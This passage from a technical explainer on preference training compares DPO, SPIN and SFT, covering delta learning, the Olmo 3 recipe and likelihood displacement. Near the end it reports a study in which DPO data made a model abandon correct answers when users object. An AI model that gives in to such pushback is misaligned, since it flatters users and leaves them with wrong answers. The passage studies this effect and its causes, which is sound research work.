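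Swamy and colleagues analyze a version of DPO with a linear loss, equal to minus the gap between the two log-ratios, so the weight on every pair is constant. If the current model generates a new rejected response for every step, the rejected term averages to zero and the expected gradient equals the SFT gradient. Their proof holds at every step and makes no assumption about which policies the model can represent.

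SPIN itself uses a logistic loss and keeps the same rejected responses for a whole round. Chen and colleagues considered the linear loss but decided against it, because it has no lower bound. Suppose 73% of the demonstrations give the scattering answer and the model starts at 40%. SFT's average push on θ is 0.73 − p, which reaches zero when p is 73%. With the linear loss and rejected answers saved from the start of the round, the push is

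(0.73 − p) − (0.40 − p) = 0.33

This doesn't depend on p, so the model passes 73% and never stops.

With the logistic loss, each round does have an endpoint. Chen and colleagues show that a fully trained round ends at

π_new ∝ π_old · (π_demo / π_old)^(1/λ)

where π_demo is the distribution of demonstrations and λ plays the part of β. This is the density-ratio minimizer from the previous section, with the old model supplying the rejected responses. At λ = 1 a single round reaches the demonstrations' distribution, the same endpoint as SFT.

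With smaller values of λ, training overshoots the demonstrations. At λ = 0.1, the first full round would raise the probability of the scattering answer from 40% to 99.9999%, and the second would lower it to almost zero. Each full round multiplies the log-odds gap between the model and the demonstrations by 1 − 1/λ, so repeated rounds converge only if λ is above 1/2. Chen and colleagues prove that a model that already matches the demonstrations is at a minimum of the loss, but this doesn't guarantee that training will reach that minimum. Real rounds stop long before the loss reaches its minimum, so these swings may not occur in practice.

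In the SPIN paper's experiments, a 7B model had already been through SFT, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds of SPIN. More epochs of SFT added less than one point. The demonstrations came from an OpenAI model, although the paper calls them human data.

SPIN's advantage over SFT was smaller in a later comparison. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, started from the same model and used 50,000 examples and ten benchmarks. The average score was 38.6 before training and 40.7 after SFT. It ranged from 39.8 to 41.1 over five rounds of SPIN, sometimes slightly above SFT and sometimes slightly below.

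The two methods can reach similar scores while changing the model in different ways. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that SPIN lowered the implicit reward of the demonstrations during the first round, and that the gap between them and the model's own responses widened only because the reward of the model's responses fell faster. The paper's alternative classifies each response separately as real or generated. In theory it has the same optimum as SFT, and it raised a Mistral 7B model's average from 48.4 to 52.4 over five rounds, while SPIN peaked at 49.3 in the third. Both papers promote a replacement for SPIN, and they share several authors.

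### Fixed chosen responses with the usual loss

Pan and colleagues keep the logistic loss and the fixed reference model, but let the current model write the rejected responses throughout training. The chosen responses stay fixed. With u for a response's log-ratio to the reference model, the average step is

β E[ σ(β(u_r − u_c)) · (∇log π(y_c) − ∇log π(y_r)) ]

The weight now varies from pair to pair, so the rejected term doesn't simply disappear. To deal with this, they replace the sigmoid with its straight-line approximation near zero:

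σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4

The constant 1/2 gives (β/2) E[∇log π(y_c)], an SFT step, because its rejected part averages to zero. The z/4 part multiplies two log-ratios by two gradients, which gives four products:

- The product u_c ∇log π(y_r) averages to zero, because the two responses are independent and the gradient averages to zero.
- The product u_r ∇log π(y_r) averages to ∇D(π ‖ π_ref), the gradient of the KL penalty.
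- The two products that contain ∇log π(y_c) combine into a correction to the SFT step.

The whole step is approximately

(β/2) E[∇log π(y_c)] − (β²/4) ∇D(π ‖ π_ref) + (β²/4) E[(u_r − u_c) ∇log π(y_c)]

Pan and colleagues treat the last term as a small change to the coefficient of the first and drop it. This leaves SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty of strength β/2. But the dropped term has the same factor, β²/4, as the penalty they keep. It also isn't a multiple of the SFT step, since u_c differs between responses. It reduces the weight on chosen responses that have already gained probability. The full expression is still weighted SFT with a KL penalty, so their conclusion holds in a slightly different form.

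We can check this against the exact endpoint. If the current model supplies the rejected responses, R equals π in the density-ratio formula, and solving for π gives

π ∝ C^(1/(1+β)) · π_ref^(β/(1+β))

At β = 0.1 the exponents are 0.91 and 0.09, so the policy is close to the distribution of chosen responses, C. Suppose 73.1% of the chosen responses give the scattering answer, compared with 40% for the reference model. SFT ends at 73.1%, the approximation at 71.8% and the exact method at 70.5%. The approximation drops the last term, which loses about half of the shift toward the reference model. At β = 1 the exact method ends at 57%, too far from 73.1% to count as imitation.

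A small β isn't quite enough for the straight-line approximation to work. The product of β and the gap u_c − u_r has to be small. This is how the approximation compares with the true sigmoid at β = 0.1:

| Gap between log-ratios | True value | Straight-line value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

When the gap exceeds 20, the approximation has the wrong sign. Raising the probability of every token in a 500-token response by 4% is enough to move the log-ratio by about 20.

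The conditions for each reduction are as follows.

| | Judged pairs | Linear SPIN | Fixed chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of chosen responses | Winners among the reference model's samples | Any fixed dataset | Any fixed dataset |
| Source of rejected responses | The losers | Current model, resampled every step | Current model, resampled every step |
| Loss | Logistic | Linear | Logistic |
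| Average step | β × SFT | SFT, up to a constant | About β/2 × SFT, plus a KL penalty |
| When it holds | First step only | Every step | While β times the gap is small |

None of these covers the usual form of DPO after its first few steps, when both responses come from a saved dataset.

### How much the chosen responses explain in practice

Pan and colleagues tested their result on the 8B SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, two public datasets, and collected responses from several sources. They scored the responses with a 27B reward model and sorted five per prompt into tiers from best to worst. They trained for two epochs with β = 0.1 and generally averaged results over three runs.

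The table compares SFT on the best tier with online DPO, in which the model writes the rejected responses. The rows for fixed DPO come from a separate experiment that paired the best tier with the worst. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Data and training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
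|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| Open Assistant 2, fixed DPO | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback, SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
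| UltraFeedback, fixed DPO | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT performs almost as well as online DPO, as the theory predicts. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT gains 23.1 points with UltraFeedback, compared with 24.9 for online DPO, and 6.0 points with Open Assistant 2, compared with 6.3.

Fixed DPO looks less like SFT. With UltraFeedback, it beats SFT by less than a point on AlpacaEval 2, but by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. Pan and colleagues don't discuss this comparison. The SFT runs used twice the learning rate, so the rejected responses may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results are a reason not to extend the online result to ordinary DPO.

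They also varied only the chosen responses, with the rejected ones always from the worst tier, and only the rejected responses, with the chosen ones always from the best tier. The next table shows the AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Tier of the varied response | UltraFeedback, chosen varied | UltraFeedback, rejected varied | Open Assistant 2, chosen varied | Open Assistant 2, rejected varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
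| Best | 36.5 | – | 20.9 | – |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| Worst | – | 36.5 | – | 20.9 |

Improving the chosen responses helps much more than making the rejected ones worse. With UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 score rises by about 2.7 points for each point the chosen responses gain on the reward model, and by about 0.5 for each point the rejected responses lose. Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend when they vary the rejected responses, but with UltraFeedback the AlpacaEval 2 score rises at every step as those responses get worse.

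Better chosen responses usually also mean a wider gap within each pair. To separate the two, the researchers built six datasets from UltraFeedback.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap to rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Raising the quality of the chosen responses while holding the gap between chosen and rejected responses nearly constant adds 8.7 points when the gap is large and 7.1 when it is small. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same adds only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from widening the gap at "constant" quality, but the chosen responses in those comparisons differ by 1.4 and 0.6 points in reward-model score, so part of the gain comes from their quality.

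A last experiment replaced some of the UltraFeedback pairs. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the starting model wrote eight responses. The best one became the new chosen response if it outscored the old one, and otherwise became the new rejected response. With chosen responses from the best tier, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20%, although TruthfulQA fell by about two points. With weaker chosen responses, the reported rise is from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4. But the 25.8 baseline matches the low-tier run, and the mixed data used the medium tier, which scored 26.7 without any replacement, so the gain is one point or less.

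All of these quality levels come from a reward model. Pan and colleagues defend this choice by reporting that DPO worked better with the reward model's rankings than with those of a language model judge. But AlpacaEval 2 also uses a language model as its judge, and that judge and the reward model may score the same surface features highly.

The best-tier responses were also probably better than what the 8B model could write. SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples does nothing on average, yet SFT on the best tier almost tripled the AlpacaEval 2 score, so these responses must have been very different from the model's usual ones. Imitation helps most when the examples are much better than the model's own responses. The experiments therefore give little evidence about what the rejected responses add when the chosen ones are no better than the model's own.

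### Responses outside the dataset

Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses also limit what DPO can achieve. One supporting result, their Theorem 4.1, is that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that can't appear in the dataset. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio independently. The loss doesn't include the log-ratio of an absent response, so its derivative with respect to that log-ratio is zero.

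But the log-ratios can't change independently, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer 1% of the time, the rejected answer 79%, and an answer outside the dataset 20%. Suppose also that each answer has its own logit, and that DPO raises the chosen logit by 2 and lowers the rejected one by 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 1% | 19% |
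| Rejected answer | 79% | 28% |
| Answer outside the dataset | 20% | 53% |

The unseen answer gains the most probability, although its logit didn't change. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise notes that changing one output of the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, necessarily affects the others. More generally, *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that if the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls, responses outside the pair must gain the difference.

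The theorem also fails when responses share parameters. Training on "Air scatters blue light more than red" will probably raise the probability of a paraphrase, and it affects answers to other questions. Taken literally, the theorem would rule this out. Any response to a new prompt is outside the dataset, so DPO couldn't change it, and the benchmark gains in the tables above would be impossible.

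How much probability moves to unseen responses depends partly on whether the chosen and rejected responses are on-policy, meaning the model being trained generated them. *3D-Properties* (2024) simulated this by giving on-policy responses an initial probability of 0.12 and off-policy responses 0.02. Unseen responses gained probability as the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, and they gained least when both were on-policy.

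A weaker version of the theorem is correct. DPO has no term that directly raises the probability of a good answer missing from the data. Its probability can rise only indirectly, and a bad answer's probability can rise in the same ways.

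## Can preference training make a model better than its examples?

In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, SFT on the chosen responses did almost as well as online DPO, but those responses were much better than what the model wrote before training. A harder test uses chosen responses that are no better than the model's own. SFT on them should either have no effect on the model's quality or make it worse. If DPO on the same responses improves the model, the improvement can't come from imitating them.

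### Weak examples paired with weaker ones

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They filtered UltraFeedback to remove every response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO |
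|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the 8B model's score by 7.8 points, while DPO with the same chosen responses raised it by 0.6. The delta learning hypothesis is that a pair can improve a model if the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some informative way, even if the model could already write something better than either. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

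A gain of 0.6 points is small enough to need a control. In a second experiment, the 8B model wrote the chosen responses itself, for 50,000 prompts, and the 3B model wrote the rejected ones, so no chosen response could be better than what the 8B model already produced. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, so that the 3B model's responses were the chosen ones, DPO lowered the average to 63.2. The gain therefore depends on which responses are labeled as better, though it is only 0.4 points.

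SFT on the 8B model's own responses lowered the average to 62.7. SFT on a model's own random samples does nothing on average. But these responses were less varied than random samples because they came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to them.

### Three headers over two

The clearest evidence comes from a toy task in which quality means the number of bold section headers in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headers per response before training.

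| Training | Headers per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headers | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

After SFT on three-header responses, the model wrote fewer headers than before. After DPO on pairs that preferred three to two, it wrote 81, although no response in the training data had more than three. The pairs with equal counts left the number almost unchanged, so DPO by itself doesn't produce headers. (SFT isn't exact imitation here either, since examples with nine headers led to almost 25.)

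No positive weight on the three-header responses could explain this result, because the model already used more than three headers. The model learned from the rejected responses that more headers are better.

### Matching a recipe with stronger teachers

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at a realistic scale. The original Tülu 3 preference data contain responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o judged at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks after DPO from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which averaged 57.2 before DPO.

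| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models, most of them much stronger | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets performed as well as the original, but the average scores understate the quality of its chosen responses. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote them, scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the Tülu checkpoint only 31.2, so on math the chosen responses were good enough for ordinary imitation to help.

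Individual benchmarks give clearer cases. On GSM8K, DPO on responses from Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the Tülu checkpoint's score from 76.0 to 79.8. The two Qwen models scored 39.2 and 66.2, so the checkpoint improved by training on responses from models weaker than itself.

Model size is a rough guide to which response is better. GPT-4o's labels favored the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs from the best dataset, and training on those labels instead of model size gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also raised the average of a different starting model, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on that model's original preference data gave 54.8.

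### How a difference can point past both generators

The density-ratio formula derived earlier for DPO's minimum, π_ref · (C/R)^(1/β), assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. This assumption fits data in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one.

Suppose a model gives the scattering answer to the sky question 80% of the time, and the chosen responses come from a worse model that gives it 60% of the time. SFT on the chosen responses lowers the first model's rate to 60%. With β = 1, DPO's result depends on where the rejected responses come from.

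| Source of rejected responses | Their share of scattering answers | Scattering answer after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model | 40% | 90% |
| The trained model before DPO | 80% | 60% |
| A better model | 90% | 40% |

When the rejected responses come from the trained model itself, DPO only imitates the chosen ones, and the model gets worse. DPO makes the scattering answer more likely when the rejected responses come from the weaker model, even though the trained model already gave that answer more often than either generator did.

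The formula can't explain the 81 headers, because it covers only responses that appear in the data. To produce them, the model has to generalize from "three is better than two" to "more is better". Geng and colleagues prove that this kind of generalization can work in a much simpler learner, logistic regression.

In their setup, an input x is a vector with d independent Gaussian coordinates. Its correct label is 1 if x is within 90° of a vector θ*, and 0 otherwise. A student and two teachers label inputs by the same rule, but each uses its own vector in place of θ*. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ*. For example, a model whose vector is 36° from θ* gets 36/180 of the labels wrong, so it is 80% accurate.

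The student trains to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's, using a linear loss like the one in the simplified version of SPIN. The average step is proportional to

θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the better and worse teachers' vectors, scaled to length one. SFT on the better teacher's labels would turn the student toward θ_c and eventually leave it exactly as accurate as that teacher. The difference θ_c − θ_r always points partly toward θ*, because θ_c is closer to θ* than θ_r is. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. Write α for the cosine of a model's angle to θ*, with α_0 for the student. Training helps if

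(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to improve the student.

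But the improvement can be tiny. If the three models' errors are exactly perpendicular, the student in this example peaks at 80.2%. After about twice the training needed to reach that peak, it falls back to 80%. If training continues indefinitely, it ends at 57%, below both teachers, having mostly learned how the teachers' errors differ.

The student does much better if the teachers make the same kind of errors, because these largely cancel in the subtraction. When the teachers have the same accuracies as before but their errors point in the same direction, the student peaks at 87% and ends at 85%. This may be one reason to take both generators from the same family, though the theorem doesn't require it.

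### Olmo 3 and the question of style

Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers adopted this recipe. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), compares SFT and DPO for a 7B reasoning model, using the same chosen responses for both. Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The average covers ten benchmarks, three of which are also listed separately.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
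|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B before this stage | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT lowered every one of the ten scores. DPO improved math and coding but lowered IFEval, the test of following instructions, by 4.5 points.

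This is strong evidence that DPO and SFT on the chosen responses can have opposite effects. It isn't evidence that a model can surpass its examples, because the model that wrote them scored 83.2 and the trained model reached 72.9. *Olmo 3* conjectures that imitating the chosen responses made the model worse, even though a better model had written them, because they were weaker than the data it had already seen. Its SFT stage had used about 2.3 million examples, including reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, some of them filtered for correctness.

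A rival explanation is that SFT pushes a model toward another model's style. SFT raises the probability of every token in the other model's text, including its habits of phrasing and layout, so a model that has already learned its own way of reasoning may lose some of its skills. DPO would avoid most of this damage if the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses share a style, because the shared style cancels out. DPO also normally uses a much lower learning rate, which limits damage from any source.

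Style probably accounts for part of the drop in score after SFT. SFT on the 8B Llama model's own responses, which were already in its style, lowered its score by 1.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the responses of weaker models. But quality matters too, because a foreign style alone wouldn't explain what Geng and colleagues found. They ran SFT on responses from Qwen models of different sizes, which presumably share much of their style. The smaller models' responses made the Tülu checkpoint worse, while responses from models stronger than the checkpoint improved it, and the gain was larger for stronger models.

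Style also cannot explain why DPO improves a model rather than just harming it less than SFT does. Reversing the labels turned the gain into a loss, even though the texts and their styles stayed the same. To separate the two explanations of SFT's failure, researchers could rewrite the chosen responses in the trained model's own style and run SFT on those.

*Olmo 3* also reports that DPO raised the model's chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in a given number of attempts, up to 32. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model's usual answers more consistent. If it had only concentrated probability on solutions the model already found fairly often, the advantage should have shrunk as the number of attempts increased.

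### Replications and failures

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on an 8B Nemotron reasoning model. SFT on solutions from s1-7B, a weaker model, lowered the Nemotron model's math scores. DPO with those same solutions as the preferred responses and s1-3B solutions as the rejected ones raised the scores about as much as DPO on DeepSeek R1 solutions that a checker had sorted into correct and incorrect.

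Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They took solutions to 3,500 problems from a single 4B model and built pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. The average math score rose from about 71.1 before training to between 71.9 and 73.0 after DPO for all four combinations, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That may be true, but preferring wrong answers to right ones should also be a poor guide to good reasoning. Some of the gain may come from DPO on almost any pairs of this kind, in which case such experiments need reversed-label controls.

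The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on Olmo 3's preference pairs at first left a mixture-of-experts model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. This kind of model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The developers traced the problem to a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the subnetworks. With the mechanism on, 54% of tokens had a different top subnetwork after DPO, compared with 5% with it off. After they switched it off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning, a more modest result than Olmo 3's.

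*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. The researchers took a preference dataset with responses written by several models and judged by a language model. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, one large and one small. Training a 1B OLMo 2 model on the original data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on single-pair data lowered the score by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs. Other models with up to 8 billion parameters also did worse when trained on single-pair data than on the original data.

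Curci and colleagues argue that the models learned to recognize the generators. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that always picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when there is no difference, finds the chosen response

½ + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 80%

of the time without reading it. More data from the same two models won't weaken this shortcut. In the actual data, Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. For two of the generator pairs, a simple classifier looked only at the formatting of GSM8K answers. Given one chosen and one rejected answer at random, it would rank the chosen one higher 83% of the time for one generator pair and 100% of the time for the other.

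If this explanation is right, drawing responses from more models should help even without a judge. With nine generators instead of two, the average gain rose from 0.6 to 1.5 points for one student, from 0.8 to 2.0 for another and from 0.2 to 0.5 for a third, but it fell slightly for the fourth. This supports the explanation only weakly, because Curci and colleagues never changed the formatting itself. The comparison also doesn't favor imitation over DPO, since a model that exaggerates the formatting differences between two generators is still learning from the contrast. It does cast doubt on how reliably the recipe works, because Geng and colleagues matched the results of judged data with two 7B to 8B students, and it isn't clear why Curci and colleagues' students didn't.

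Some studies of very small models found little difference between DPO and SFT. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The best SFT checkpoint was 89.87% accurate, and DPO raised this to 90.05% in a single run, a difference of about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs.

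Feng and Yang got this result because their task has only two labels, so lowering the wrong one's probability is the same as raising the right one's. They also left out the reference model, which makes the DPO loss −log σ(βz), where z is the log-odds of the correct label. The SFT loss is −log σ(z). The two would be identical with β = 1, and their choice of β = 0.2 changes only how much weight each example gets. DPO is weighted SFT here because there is no third answer the model could extrapolate toward.

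*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) reports a larger advantage for SFT over DPO. On a combined measure of helpfulness and harmlessness, a 350-million-parameter model scored 32 before training, 52 after SFT on the chosen responses, 41 after DPO alone and 55 after both. But the test had only 100 prompts, and DPO made one pass over the data, training only small matrices added to the model, while SFT made two passes.

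### When the quality of the chosen responses matters

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered far more than that of the rejected ones, which seems to contradict delta learning. The starting model can't explain the difference, because both groups used the 8B Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint.

Much of the conflict disappears if we compare the chosen responses with what the checkpoint being trained could already write. Pan and colleagues' best chosen responses were far better than the checkpoint's own, and Geng and colleagues agree that SFT works in that case. The two groups' results differ most when the chosen responses are at or below the checkpoint's level, where SFT stops helping but DPO can still help.

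The source of the rejected responses also matters. Online DPO approximates SFT only because the current model generates the rejected responses. In delta learning, a weaker model generates them and they stay fixed. Their average gradient points toward the weaker model, and DPO moves the trained model in the opposite direction.

Making the rejected responses worse also seems to help mainly when they are close in quality to the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, and then leveled off. Olmo 3's developers gained nothing when they updated an older judged dataset with better generators, apparently because both responses in most pairs were now good. Adding responses from weak models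 and always rejecting the worst one raised the model's average score from 55.4 to 57.4.

Some results don't fit this account. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen responses stopped helping DPO much once they reached the checkpoint's own level, whereas Pan and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising with the quality of the chosen responses, up to their best tier. Geng's result is an average over eleven benchmarks, while Pan's comes from AlpacaEval 2 alone, where a language model judges the style of an answer as well as its content. A positive quality gap between chosen and rejected responses doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Training the checkpoint to prefer Qwen 72B's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. In those runs, both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable. Both were much better than the checkpoint's own, so DPO may have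 been training it away from good behavior.

### The price of extrapolation

The model that wrote 81 headers had turned nearly every word into a header. The preference pairs rewarded more headers, and the model added them far past the point where they make a response easier to read. A comparison gives a direction but no stopping point, whereas in SFT on good examples, the examples themselves are the stopping point.

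Developers have to limit the distance by other means. In *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles flattened or fell after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising, so the developers tuned the size of the dataset. They also found that the chosen responses were often much longer than the rejected ones, and that training on them made the model wordy. For the chat model, they kept only conversational pairs whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

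Length is easy to measure and filter, but other differences between two generators are harder to see. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and averaged the results over eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?" The 7B Olmo 3 chat model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

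In about half of the DPO data, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The 32B model gives in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. Training on that half alone raised the trained model's rate of giving in to 35%, while training on it with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses from the whole dataset produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. We would expect this pattern from the density-ratio formula, using the rate of giving in as a stand-in for the probability of a response.

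Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the few in which a user corrected a fact contained no sycophantic agreement. A language model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, judging by the model's internal activations, didn't reduce the effect. Varying the generators is a more promising remedy. The half of the data in which GPT-4.1 had picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 models increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did.

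## What happens when a model is trained against rejected responses?

Contrasting chosen and rejected responses can move a model beyond its examples, but it gives training no stopping point. Both effects come from the negative weight on the rejected response. SFT's loss, −log π, reaches its minimum of zero when the model always gives the demonstrated response. For a rejected response the sign is reversed, and the loss, log π, keeps falling as the response's probability drops from 1% to 0.01% to 0.0001%. This loss also doesn't depend on which other responses become more likely.

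### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model gives the scattering answer to the sky question 30% of the time, the ocean answer 20% of the time, and a third answer, which appears in no preference pair, 50% of the time. Each answer has its own logit. A gradient step of size 1 against the ocean answer lowers its logit by one minus its probability, or 0.8. The step raises every other logit by that answer's current probability, which is 0.3 for the scattering answer and 0.5 for the third answer.

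| | Before | After one step against the ocean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering answer | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Ocean answer | 20.0% | 6.8% |
| Third answer | 50.0% | 62.5% |

About 95% of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. The result is worse if the rejected answer was already unlikely. If the scattering answer starts at 30%, the rejected ocean answer at 2% and the third answer at 68%, the same step lowers the ocean answer by less than two percentage points, but the scattering answer falls to 23% and the third rises to 76%.

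DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and with separate logits this cancels the side effects. The scattering answer's logit rises as much as the ocean answer's falls, and the third answer's stays the same. With a single pair, the chosen answer's probability can therefore only rise.

But the DPO loss doesn't require it to rise. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with the same starting probabilities. The table adds two other policies for comparison.

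| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Counterexample | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Unseen answer unchanged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Perfect imitation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the rejected answer's probability is zero, the DPO loss is zero however the remaining probability is split between the chosen answer and the unseen one. In the counterexample, the chosen answer is less likely than before training and the unseen answer has 80% of the probability. Gradient descent on separate logits would never reach that split from this starting point. A real language model can reach a similar one because its answers share parameters.

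### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the chosen responses' log-probability while the preference loss also falls. Earlier work attributed this to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. To test whether any of these was necessary for displacement, the researchers trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-token responses. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest drop during training for some of the token pairs, each averaged over ten prompts.

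| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Included "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

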